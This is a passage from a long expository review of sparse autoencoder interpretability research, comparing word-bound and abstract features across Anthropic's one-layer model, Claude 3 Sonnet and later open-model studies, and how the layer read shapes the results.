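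Neither argument proves that the model itself stores these combinations. The model might represent "the" and mathematics separately, and the autoencoder might merge them because its penalty favours fewer features being active at once. Bricken and colleagues take this possibility seriously but believe the model uses combinations at least to some extent. They did not run an experiment to distinguish the two explanations.

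In either case, combinations require many dictionary features. Describing 50 common tokens in 100 contexts takes 150 features if tokens and contexts have separate features, but 5,000 if each pair has its own. So a dictionary could consist largely of token-in-context features even if the model distinguished only a modest number of tokens and contexts. The number of features is therefore a poor guide to how much the model has learned.

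### What remained when the weights were shuffled

Some of these features might come mostly from the statistics of the text rather than from what the model learned. To test this, the researchers shuffled the entries within each of the trained model's weight matrices, which kept the same values but destroyed their arrangement. They then trained a dictionary on the scrambled model's activations.

The dictionary contained many single-token features, including ones for "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. The other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code or LaTeX, a format for typesetting mathematics. The researchers could not find interpretations of these other features that made much sense.

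Single-token features can appear even in a scrambled model, because each vocabulary item still has its own fixed embedding, which leaves a recognisable trace in the MLP activations. An autoencoder can reduce its error by giving a common token its own feature, whether or not the model has learned anything about that token.

The researchers took 20 examples from the top of each feature's activation range and labelled the feature single-token if the same token had the highest activation in all 20. The scrambled model had more single-token features than the trained one. Its single-token features were also purer, often firing on the same token even at their weakest. That made them easy to describe, and the scrambled model's features had a higher median automated score than those of A/1.

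The trained model was favoured by two other measures, human ratings and a test in which Claude used a feature's description to judge which tokens the feature makes more likely. Median accuracy on this test was 74% for A/1 and 50%, the same as guessing, for the scrambled model. Among features that were not single-token, A/1 also had higher automated scores, while the scrambled model's scores resembled those of ordinary neurons.

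Single-token features are therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned. Coherent context and token-in-context features are better evidence, because the researchers found nothing similar in the control that they could interpret. But shuffling disrupted the embeddings, the attention layer and the MLP together, so it cannot show which of them a feature for "the" in mathematics depends on.

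### Did these features dominate?

Bricken and colleagues describe token-in-context features as one of the most common motifs they found. They had not expected these features, which makes it less likely that they saw them because they were looking for them. But they also write that the features vary enormously and that "no concise summary will capture their breadth". They never sort a whole dictionary, or a random sample of one, by type.

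The count of over a hundred features for "the" cannot fill that gap. A/4 has more features than A/2, which has 16,384, so a hundred features are less than 1% of A/4. The families for other common words would add to the total, but the researchers do not say by how much. The closest they come to counting features by type is the single-token label in the control experiment, which separates single-token features from all others.

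A blinded rater scored a sample of 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. The scale measured how confident, consistent and specific an interpretation was, so a feature for one token and a feature for an idea could both have earned full marks. Sorting the sampled features into these two kinds would have shown how common each was. Cho and colleagues later counted single-token features in GPT-2 Small and found 91% of them in its first layer.

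Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) is a small independent check. Nanda trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on a different one-layer model, which had been trained on web text and Python code. About 60% of the features fired very rarely and seemed uninterpretable. He looked at the first eight of the others and could interpret six. The features he describes include one for headlines in title case, one for " though" and one for the word after "de", "se" or "le". Another fires on phrases like "and I" and predicts "'ll", so it detects a grammatical pattern.

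All six features stay close to the form of the text, as in Anthropic's model, but six are too few to estimate the proportion that are abstract. If 39% of the interpretable features had been abstract, a random draw of six would still have included none of them about one time in twenty.

Features tied to words also appear in models with more than one layer. Bricken and colleagues compare their work with Smith's *Really strong features found in residual stream* (2023), which covers the six-layer model Pythia-70M. Most of the more than 3,000 features were for single words or for groups such as "not" and "'t", though there were exceptions, including an apparent German feature. Smith wrote the report quickly, before comparing the results with baselines, but it gives some reason to doubt that having only one layer fully explains the pattern.

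Anthropic's dictionaries also held features for longer strings. One predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". In A/4, a series of features fires in turn through a stock phrase from software licences, as if the model had memorised it. Another feature fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and is active on 0.02% of all tokens. Such a specific feature can be that active only because the Pile contains so much scientific writing, so the training data shaped what the dictionaries contained.

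Anthropic called the earlier features "rather superficial" when it announced the Sonnet results in May 2024. Its examples were uppercase text, DNA sequences, surnames in citations, nouns in mathematics and function arguments in Python. The last three are broader than a feature for "the" in one kind of text. A surname feature covers many different names, and a feature for function arguments depends on a word's role in the code. But each is confined to one setting, and an abstract version would also have to work in others, such as other programming languages.

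The clearest exceptions to the pattern are features for places. A/3 has features for Australia, Canada, Africa and Israel-Palestine, which predict locations in those regions where a location fits the grammar. Bricken and colleagues say that these vaguely resemble the "region neurons" that Goh and colleagues found in models that handle both images and text. A feature that links a region to its various place names is not tied to one token or script, but it may depend only on words that often occur together, which a single attention layer can gather. Bricken and colleagues did not test whether the features still activate when the text is translated or paraphrased, so how abstract they are is unknown.

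The resemblance was weaker for people. Goh and colleagues had found neurons that respond to particular individuals, including one for Donald Trump. The one-layer dictionaries had a somewhat similar feature, but their person features were narrow. They responded to a name and predicted the words that follow it, or predicted the name itself. The multimodal models also had neurons for emotions, but Bricken and colleagues found no clear counterpart to these. They compared their features with published examples, a method that could easily miss an emotion feature that was rare or took an unfamiliar form.

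## What the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries contained

In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found features for places, people, emotions and errors in code. They tested a few of these by changing the input's language, medium or meaning, and each test rules out different simpler explanations.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known feature comes from the largest dictionary and fires on references to San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge. To check this description, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations using a rubric. Opus rated the strong activations as highly consistent with the description. Weaker activations also occurred on references to similar bridges, monuments and other San Francisco landmarks.

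Those ratings show that the feature is specific. The researchers found it harder to measure sensitivity, or how reliably the feature fires when a text is about the bridge. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Korean, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, and removed any English in brackets. The Golden Gate feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every sentence. Coincidence is not a plausible explanation, since about 12 million features in this dictionary are alive, and neither is shared spelling, since the Russian sentence uses a translation of the name and the Greek one spells out its English sounds in Greek letters.

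However, each sentence contains the bridge's name in some form, so a feature could pass this test by linking a few versions of that name, much as a multilingual feature for "bridge" links a few translations of one word. A description that never named the bridge would be a harder test.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires on pictures of the bridge, even though the dictionary's training data contained no images. To filter out features that fire strongly on almost any image, the researchers excluded those that were active on an image of the singer Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the Golden Gate feature was the most active on an image of the bridge, followed by two features for San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails. But the researchers picked their images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, and do not report how often the feature misses the bridge or fires on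 something else.

Two computer security features connect text and images more broadly. One fires on insecure code and on images of people bypassing security measures. The other fires on discussions of software backdoors and on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. The text and images have no object in common, so the connection must be something like secret or unauthorised access.

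With the Golden Gate feature fixed at ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature's direction influences the output, although such a high value would not occur in ordinary text.

Even on a single word, features of several kinds are active together. These are the five most active features on "Bridge" in the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge":

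| Rank | What the feature fires on | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Golden Gate Bridge | Abstract |
| 2 | The word "bridge" in several languages | Abstract, with about one word per language |
| 3 | Words in phrases involving "Golden Gate" | Token-in-context |
| 4 | "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, in several languages | Token-in-context, but multilingual |
| 5 | Names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square | Abstract if it also fires on descriptions |

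The feature for "Bridge" in the names of bridges resembles the one-layer model's feature for "the" in mathematics, because both fire on one word in one kind of setting. The "Bridge" feature also fires on the German "Brücke", so a feature can be multilingual and still follow a narrow pattern of words.

### Errors and addition in code

The researchers used computer code for more demanding tests because code can be precisely judged correct or incorrect. One feature in the smallest dictionary fires almost continuously after a variable in a short Python function is misspelled as "rihgt".

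In further tests, the feature also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on typos in English prose, so it was not detecting typos in general. It did fire on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so it was not limited to typos in code.

The examples the researchers found in existing text are less clear. Several contain names that describe the problem, such as "thisFunctionCrashes" and "notAValidPythonModule", so the feature may partly respond to words about failure. The misspelled variable is better evidence because it contains no such words. The researchers do not claim that this feature covers every bug, and they suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

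Changing the feature's value also changed Sonnet's output as expected. At a high value, Sonnet produced an error message for code without a bug. At a large negative value, it predicted what buggy code would have printed without the bug. With one prompt, it also rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on details of the prompt.

Another feature fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fired on the name "bar" when the code defined bar as addition, but not when the code defined it as multiplication. It also fired when bar called a second function, "foo", that did the adding, but not when foo multiplied. The word "bar" alone can't explain this pattern, because the pattern depends on the definition of another function. When the researchers forced the feature on in code that did no addition, Sonnet responded as if it had to add.

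In tests, the error feature keeps firing when the form of the code changes, and the addition feature's activation changes when a name stays the same but its meaning changes. An abstract feature should pass both kinds of test, but the study applied both to few features.

### Sadness and the desire to be alone

Templeton and colleagues also looked for the features behind particular predictions. In one text, John says, "I want to be alone right now," and the next sentence begins "John feels". The researchers compared the logits for "sad" and "happy" as the next word and estimated how much each feature contributed to the difference:

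$$a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\big(\ell_{\text{sad}} - \ell_{\text{happy}}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream at the middle layer, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ are the feature's strength and direction. The gradient measures how a small change in the stream affects the difference between the two logits. The result, called the feature's attribution, approximates the effect of switching the feature off. The researchers also measured that effect directly by setting each active feature to zero and running the rest of the model.

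Both methods gave the same top two features. One fires on a need or desire to be alone, and the other on sadness. The examples for the first include "space to think" and "some time to himself", which do not contain the word "alone". The examples for sadness include sorrow, crying and mourning. Both features therefore cover a range of wordings, though the researchers do not report testing them in other languages. The sadness feature is also active before Sonnet has written any word for an emotion, which suggests that it has partly inferred John's mood by its middle layer.

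Ranking features by average activation on the text gives a different list. Among features that don't fire on the start-of-text marker, the feature for a desire to be alone still ranks first, followed by one for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone". The middle layer therefore represents both particular words in the sentence and the state of mind it expresses.

The choice of ranking made a larger difference when the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features with the most effect on the answer, Sacramento, were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When ranked by activation, the Lakers feature was only 70th and the California feature 97th. Across this prompt and the one about John, a feature's measured effect correlated with its attribution at about 0.81, but with its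 activation at only 0.12.

A study that lists the most active features will therefore tend to miss some of those that matter most for the answer. But ranking features by effect does not always find abstract ones. The researchers call the Bryant prompt somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts the features with the largest effects mainly concerned the model's output or low-level details of the input.

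### Features for words, lists and syntax

The supplementary list of safety-related features includes another feature like those for "be" and "alone", this one for the word "vulnerability" in the context of computer security. If that description is right, it is a token-in-context feature of the kind that Bricken and colleagues often found, but it comes from a far larger model and a dictionary trained on that model's middle layer.

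Other features depend on the layout of a text. Some fire at a particular position in each line of a list, whatever the line contains. They do not fire on the first line, probably because the text is not yet identifiable as a list. Such a feature could fire on many different tokens and so have high token distribution entropy without representing anything about the subject of the text.

Many code features are similarly low-level. They mark elements of syntax, and together they resemble syntax highlighting in a code editor. The researchers chose them mainly because they fired on Python examples. Some also fired on related languages such as Java, but not on more distant ones such as Haskell. The researchers expected more abstract features to fire across more programming languages, but the code error feature was the only concrete example they had found. They did not report a similar range of languages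 for the addition feature.

Sonnet's dictionaries contain both word features and abstract features, so concepts do not simply replace word features in a larger model. The difference from the one-layer model could be that abstract features were added, that word features became a smaller share of the dictionary, or both. The examples support the addition of abstract features but don't show whether word features became a smaller share.

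### How the researchers chose their examples

Choosing the middle layer and filtering with contrasting prompts both made abstract features easier to find. The researchers also chose the first four features in the paper, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, for their straightforward interpretations, so that Opus could score them reliably. They state that these four do not represent the dictionaries as a whole. For most features, the paper shows only a few examples from the 20 texts that activate the feature most strongly, but larger random samples are available online.

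This kind of selection limits what the examples can show about the typical feature. It doesn't weaken the evidence that abstract features exist, because a search can find a feature that fires on both Korean text about a bridge and a photograph of the same bridge only if the dictionary contains one. When Anthropic announced the results, it wrote of features for entities such as cities and people, "These features are multimodal and multilingual". The paper more cautiously claims that many features are, but gives no count.

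The researchers compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Opus described each one and predicted its activations, and the features scored significantly higher. The features were also more specific than the neurons. Neither measure tests for abstractness, because a feature for the word "alone" could do well on both. If the researchers had also sorted the 100 features by kind, they could have estimated the share of abstract ones to within about ten percentage points.

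### Shared grammar in Llama 3 and Aya

Other researchers have since looked for multilingual features in models whose weights are public. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studied grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense in two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Cohere's Aya-23-8B. Over 90% of Llama 3's training text is English, while Cohere designed Aya for 23 languages.

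For each model, they trained a dictionary on the residual stream at layer 16, the middle layer, using 250 million tokens from the Pile, which is mostly English. For each grammatical property in each language, they also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the model's activations. They used a method related to attribution to find the 32 features that most influenced each probe.

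The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, measured as shared features divided by all features on either list. At 50%, two languages share about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it. The overlap was similar in the two models for most properties, so Llama 3 shared features across languages despite its mostly English training.

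To test how much the probes depended on shared features, the researchers ablated every feature that was on the lists of at least two languages. For Llama 3, the probes' average performance fell to 61%, close to chance. Ablating only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it almost as much, to 64%, so the probes relied mostly on features shared by many languages.

A probe can rely on information that the model does not use, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed features while the model translated sentences. Changing a single feature often turned a singular into a plural, or the present tense into the past, in several languages. For some properties one feature was not enough, and some changes produced garbled text. Some features that strongly affected the probes had little effect on what the model wrote.

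This is stronger evidence of sharing across languages than the Wikipedia test, because it covers many languages and properties and measures what happens when the shared features are removed. It also broadens what counts as abstract. A feature for plurals in several languages tracks a grammatical function across different surface forms, even though it has no subject matter like a bridge or a bug. But Brinkmann and colleagues also chose the middle layer because they expected abstract features there. They selected features for their influence on grammar, so their overlap figures do not measure what share of the whole dictionary is multilingual.

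### Images and text in other models

*Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025), a preliminary report from Anthropic, describes further links between words and pictures, using drawings made entirely of text. Features from the middle layers of later Claude models fire on matching parts of different drawings. One feature fires on prose about eyes in several languages and on the eyes of faces drawn with keyboard characters or in SVG, a code format for graphics.

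The symbol "@" activates this feature only after earlier lines have begun to form a face, and the activation disappears if the eyes come before the face in the code. The feature therefore depends on the symbol's role in the drawing. Tarng and colleagues mainly studied concrete things such as eyes, mouths and dogs, and left open whether features for artistic style would behave the same way.

The closest open counterpart to Anthropic's test with photographs is *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a trained linear adapter to connect an existing image encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google language model. They left the language model unchanged, so they could use public dictionaries that Google had trained on the model's activations for text. For each of 1,000 images, they removed very common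 features, took the three most active of the rest, and asked GPT-4o whether any of the three features' descriptions strongly matched something in the image.

The match rate rose steeply in the middle-to-late layers and levelled off around layer 18 of 26. Features learned from text can therefore fire on suitable images even if the language model has never trained on images. However, the adapter had learned to convert images into a form the language model could use, and the match was weaker at earlier layers. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same late convergence in Gemma models but not in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training the adapter to produce activations that the text dictionaries could reconstruct roughly tripled the match rate. The Golden Gate result therefore does not necessarily hold in every model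 that accepts images.

Other groups trained dictionaries on images and text together. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, applied Anthropic's 2024 recipe to LLaVA-NeXT 7B, an open model that combines a language model with an image encoder. Human raters described randomly chosen features once from text and once from images, and counted a feature as multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The model mostly represented text and images separately, but the share of multimodal features grew in deeper layers.

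Rajaram and colleagues also tried to change how the model described an image by adding text-derived directions to its image tokens, but this worked no better than adding random directions. In this model, deleting the image tokens after layer 12 made almost no difference to the coherence of its descriptions, because the information had already moved to the text tokens. A feature that fires on both text and images in a late layer may therefore have little influence on how the model describes an image. In a different set-up, however, after their extra training, Kravets and colleagues used text features to remove or replace objects in a model's description of a scene.

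An exploratory test in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) gave a more favourable result for LLaVA 1.5. For most of the object classes examined, the most active 1% of features overlapped between text and images. But this overlap does not show that each shared feature has one clear meaning. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) measured the consistency of features in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba. At layer 15, features from an ordinary dictionary scored 0.869 on text but only 0.492 on images. For instance, a feature for a park bench could also fire on the grass around it.

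*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) counts textual, visual and multimodal features in a dictionary for LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a kind of count that is missing for Sonnet. It covers the first 5,000 of the dictionary's 131,072 features. Another model described each feature twice, once from its five strongest text examples and once from its five strongest image examples. A feature counted as multimodal if the two descriptions were similar enough. The method labelled 2,291 features as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal, and left the other 2,107 unlabelled.

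By this count, 2.6% of the features were multimodal. A stricter threshold for how similar the descriptions must be lowers the figure to 0.5%, and a looser one raises it to 4.5%. The figure also depends on the test data. Among the first 1,000 features, Lanza and colleagues found 19 multimodal ones with their main dataset and 9 with another. The method may miss features whose subject rarely appears in the test images. Sonnet's share could be much higher, but hand-picked examples like the Golden Gate Bridge feature can't show this, because they would look equally impressive if only one feature in forty were multimodal.

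## The effect of the layer being read

Anthropic trained its dictionaries on activations from the only layer of its small model and from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers can isolate the effect of the layer by training dictionaries of the same size, with the same recipe, at several layers of a single model. Such studies consistently find that features become less tied to single tokens after the first layers, but their results differ on where features shared between languages are most common.

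### Token entropy in trained and random networks

Heap and colleagues trained dictionaries on the residual streams of Pythia models, covering every layer of the smallest models and every fourth layer of the largest. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the stream has dimensions and used only the 32 strongest on each token. In the trained models, token distribution entropy rose with depth, meaning that a feature's strongest activations were less concentrated on one vocabulary item in deeper layers.

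The rise with depth depends on what the attention and MLP blocks have learned. In randomized networks with just as many layers, features stayed tied to one or a few vocabulary items at every depth. Features also did not broaden with depth in a version that kept the trained embeddings and randomized everything else. Even random attention weights mix information from earlier tokens into each position, so this mixing alone does not explain the rise. The difference would not have been visible in automated interpretability scores, which were often similar for trained and random networks.

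The result shows that deeper features follow single tokens less closely, but entropy measures only how widely a feature's activations spread across tokens, so it cannot show how many of these features follow a meaning instead.

### A model of clinical records

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, found a similar change in a model that does not process ordinary language. The model has 14.5 million parameters and predicts the next event in a patient's record, such as a diagnosis, a drug or a laboratory result. Each event code is a token. The researchers trained dictionaries of 3,072 features at ten points along the residual stream, and compared two of those points in detail:

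| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that fire on one token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one clinical category | 85.3% | 4.4% |
| Entropy over clinical categories (nats) | 0.06 | 0.43 |

At layer 0, the input to the network, the stream holds little besides the event's own embedding, so features for single events are almost inevitable. The layer-6 features are broader, but about 92% of them still draw more than half of their activation from one category, such as drugs or laboratory tests.

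One layer-6 feature fires on benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination typical of patients sedated on a ventilator. This resembles an abstract feature because different codes indicate the same clinical situation. However, the researchers picked it as an illustration, and only 21% of features reappeared when they retrained dictionaries from different random starting points.

With the same limit of 16 features per event, the dictionary captured almost all of the variance at layer 0 but only 85% at layer 6, the worst fit of any layer. Some broad features at layer 6 may therefore cover several things that the dictionary lacked the capacity to separate.

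### Where single-token features are found

Cho and colleagues counted single-token features layer by layer on a much larger scale. They analysed 3.9 million features from public dictionaries for six models, ranging in size from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B.

The contrast between layers is sharpest in GPT-2 Small. Of its 364 single-token features, 331 (91%) are in layer 0, 17 are in layer 1, and 16 are spread over the other ten layers. The directions of the features also change abruptly between layers 0 and 1. Cho and colleagues looked for a match to each feature in the next layer, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). They found no match in layer 1 for 86.8% of layer-0 features, compared with 16.0% of layer-1 features that had no match in layer 2.

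Part of the concentration arises because the GPT-2 dictionaries read the residual stream as it enters each layer, so "layer 0" is the embedding before any attention. At that point, a token's vector depends only on the token and its position, so a dictionary can learn little except token and position features. Most of the layer-0 features that fail the strict test for single-token features probably respond to word fragments or groups of related words.

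The public dictionaries for Gemma in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) were trained on the stream after each layer's MLP block, so even the layer-0 dictionary reads activations that include one round of attention. In Gemma-2-2B, only 3% of the single-token features that Cho and colleagues found are in layer 0. Even so, 82.8% of all layer-0 features have no match in layer 1, so the abrupt change is not limited to dictionaries that read bare embeddings.

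The 3% figure comes from a different test, which measures how similar a feature's direction is to the token embeddings. A feature passes only if its gap ratio, computed from those similarities, is in the top 1% for its layer. At most about 164 of the 16,384 features in each layer of Gemma-2-2B can therefore pass, and the counts for the first 12 layers range from 82 to 157. This limit would hide a concentration like GPT-2's in certain layers, so the test gives little evidence that Gemma's single-token features are spread evenly across layers.

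Neither test checks whether a feature fires on every occurrence of its word. The first uses only a feature's top activating tokens, which could all be "the" for a feature that fires on "the" only in mathematical prose. The counts may therefore include some token-in-context features, and they do not show how common such features are at each layer.

### Prevalence across models and dictionary families

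Cho and colleagues also report that single-token features become rarer as models grow, with a prevalence of 1.48% in GPT-2 Small, 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. These percentages are easy to misread because they divide the count for the whole model by the number of features in one layer. The GPT-2 Small figure is 364 single-token features divided by 24,576. The dictionaries for all 12 layers have 294,912 features, so the prevalence across the whole model is only 0.12%. The last column below gives corrected figures for the Gemma models, assuming their reported percentages follow the same definition.

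| Model | Layers | Features per layer, relative to width of stream | Reported prevalence | Share of all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 32 times | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 7.1 times | 0.47% | 0.018% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 4.6 times | 0.14% | 0.003% |

The correction makes the decline steeper, about 37-fold instead of 11-fold. But the assumption behind it may be wrong, because Cho and colleagues report a prevalence of 0.50% for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B alone, higher than their figure for the whole model. That is impossible if both figures use the same test and denominator.

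The models also differ in ways other than size. The larger models have smaller dictionaries relative to the width of the stream, and GPT-2's layer 0 comes before any attention. Cho and colleagues treat the trend as descriptive because it is based on three models. They consider the two Gemma models the fairest comparison because these share a tokenizer and a family of dictionaries.

The gap between families of dictionaries is larger still, with prevalence 46 times as high in Gemma-2-9B as in the Llama-3.1-8B dictionaries from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024). Much of this gap probably comes from the first test, which relies on activation values. He and colleagues trained their dictionaries to use a fixed number of features per token, then converted them to use a threshold, which changed those values. When Cho and colleagues used feature directions instead, they found 2,872 single-token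 features in the same Llama dictionaries, all of which fired on their expected token at least once in a sample of text.

Cho and colleagues tested whether these features affect the model's output by deleting them one at a time and measuring the logit of the feature's token. They tested 208 layers across seven pairings of a model with a family of dictionaries. At 178 of those layers, deleting single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than deleting comparable features did.

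The size of the effect depended on the dictionary family. Cho and colleagues also ranked the feature's token in a prediction read directly from the residual stream at the layer where they made the deletion. The token stayed within twice its original rank for 96% to 98% of features in the Llama Scope dictionaries, compared with 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope on the Gemma-2 models. Other features seem to compensate for the deletion more often in the Llama Scope dictionaries. A difference between two models' features can therefore come from the dictionaries, even when both dictionaries read the residual stream.

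### Where features shared between languages peak

Studies of multilingual features suggest that abstraction rises and then falls across the layers, so the last layer is not the best place to look for abstract features. Karne measured the overlap between features active on an English sentence and on its Russian paraphrase at all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B. The overlap fell in the first layer or two, climbed to a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declined. Harrasse and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in their multilingual score for 12-layer models. In a version trained without English, the score peaked at layers 5 and 6.

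The decline is likely because the last layers must predict a specific next token, which depends on the language. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched for features that fire often in one of 15 languages and much less in the others. They found 540 among about two million in Llama-3.2-1B, mostly in the middle and late layers. They also calculated which tokens each feature makes more likely. In shallower layers these tended to be generic tokens, often English ones, while in deeper layers they were increasingly tokens from the feature's own language.

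The studies disagree about the early layers. Harrasse and colleagues describe those layers as mostly language-specific, but Andrylie and colleagues found that the most widely shared features are concentrated in the early and middle layers. Both groups examined Llama-3.2-1B, so a difference between models does not explain the conflict. Their methods do differ:

| | Where the features come from | What counts as shared | Where sharing is greatest |
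|---|---|---|---|
| Karne | Residual stream, last token of a sentence | Features active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase | Lower-middle layers |
| Harrasse and colleagues | MLP blocks, through cross-layer transcoders | Activity spread evenly over five languages, with frequent features weighted more | Middle layers |
| Andrylie and colleagues | MLP outputs | Very frequent features active in 9 to 15 of 15 languages | Early to middle layers |

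Andrylie and colleagues considered only features that fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language. Such frequent features may track punctuation or common grammatical patterns, which a model could recognise in its early layers. The result also depends on how many languages must share a feature for it to count as shared. Features shared by two to eight languages were concentrated in the middle and late layers, like the language-specific ones.

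Harrasse and colleagues suggest that tokenization helps explain the language-specific features in early layers. Their tokenizer often splits Arabic words into small fragments, and much of the computation in the layers up to the third goes into reassembling the words. The way a vocabulary divides each language therefore partly determines how early a model can represent a meaning in the same way across languages.

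The number of features shared across languages does not always change much with depth. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) compares the top 100 features for informal language in each of three languages and finds nine on all three lists at layer 9 and ten at layer 20. The directions of the shared features do, however, form a more coherent group at the deeper layer.

### What the model can use at each layer

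These maps show where features are active, but not when the model can use the information. Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested this in *Language Defaults Before Content*, using sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as from Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as from Kashmiri to English. They copied the residual stream at the prompt's last token from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied it from a successful run on a different sentence.

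In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying had little effect before layer 15. At layers 15 and 16, it could switch the output to English, and copying from the wrong sentence worked just as well. The sentence's content first made a difference at layer 17. On a separate four-choice reading test, copying from the right passage raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while copying from the wrong passage left it near chance. The choice of a specific language other than English came at about layer 24. Two other models showed the same order at somewhat different depths.

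Layer 17 is later than the lower-middle peak in Karne's measurements, but the two results are compatible. Qian and Scherrer changed only the last position of the prompt, so they measured the layer at which the content became available there. Other positions could have represented it in earlier layers.

They also found that dictionaries largely missed the direction that switches the output to English. At layers 15 and 16, the 50 most relevant features captured only about half of this direction, compared with 80% at layer 13. Adding or removing selected features did not switch the language at all. A layer map based on features can therefore leave out information the model uses.

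Even so, the evidence gives some support to Anthropic's decision to read Sonnet's activations halfway through the model. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also predicted highly abstract features there, citing an experiment in which changing the middle of the residual stream was most effective at flipping the sentiment of a model's output. A dictionary for Sonnet's final layers might have contained fewer features shared between languages and more for particular output tokens. Anthropic's choice of layer may therefore have made the contrast with 2023 look larger than a comparison of whole models would.

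### A layer that is both first and last

The one-layer model does not correspond to any single layer of a deeper model. Its MLP block is as close to the input as a first layer and as close to the output as a last one. For a feature with strength $f_i$ and direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ in the MLP activations, the effect on the logit of vocabulary item *v* is approximately

$$\Delta \ell_v \approx f_i\,\mathbf{u}_v^{\top} W_{\text{out}}\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

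Here $W_{\text{out}}$ is the MLP block's second matrix and $\mathbf{u}_v$ is the item's vector in the unembedding. Everything after $f_i$ is fixed once training ends, so the feature always raises and lowers the same logits in the same proportions, and its strength sets only the size of the change. The feature has no other effect on the model, because no later layer takes it as input.

In the middle of a deep model, a feature can be useful without favouring any particular next token. In Sonnet, for example, later layers could combine the California feature with the request for a capital to answer the question about Kobe Bryant. In the one-layer model, a California feature could only raise the probability of certain next tokens directly. Training does not favour intermediate results in that model that would help only a later step.

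This helps explain why token-in-context features, such as the one for "the" in mathematical prose, suit a one-layer model. They respond to a combination of token and context that the model can detect after one round of attention, and they predict the next token.

Cho and colleagues found that in deeper models these two roles are split between layers, with early features acting mostly through later layers and late features acting mostly on the output. When they deleted single-token features from Gemma-2-2B, the direct effect on the token's logit was 13 to 30 times as large in the last quarter of the layers as in the first. Deletions in the first quarter caused 7 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers that followed as deletions in the last quarter.

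The Anthropic studies therefore differ in more than whether the layer is early or in the middle. A dictionary for the first MLP block of a deep model would show features that are close to the input but that later layers can still use. One for the last block would show features that are close to the output and can draw on many rounds of processing. If token-in-context features were common only in the last block, the demands of prediction would be the better explanation, whereas if they were common only in the first, the limited processing before it would be. The layer comparisons so far do not separate token-in-context features from other kinds, so they cannot settle this.

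Small models also have features closely tied to the output well before their last layer. In a study described in the 2024 primer, layer 8 of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small had features for local context that promote small sets of tokens. Reading a layer past the model's midpoint therefore does not guarantee abstract features.

### MLP activations or the residual stream

Anthropic also changed the site it read, from MLP activations to the residual stream. After layer *L*, the stream at one position is

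$$\mathbf{r}_L = \mathbf{e} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (\mathbf{a}_l + \mathbf{m}_l)$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ is the token's embedding, and $\mathbf{a}_l$ and $\mathbf{m}_l$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer *l*. The training loss penalises a dictionary for failing to rebuild any part of this sum, including the embedding. A dictionary for the stream therefore has a reason to keep features for the current token at every depth, unless later blocks cancel or swamp the embedding. MLP activations contain only what one block has computed from the stream.

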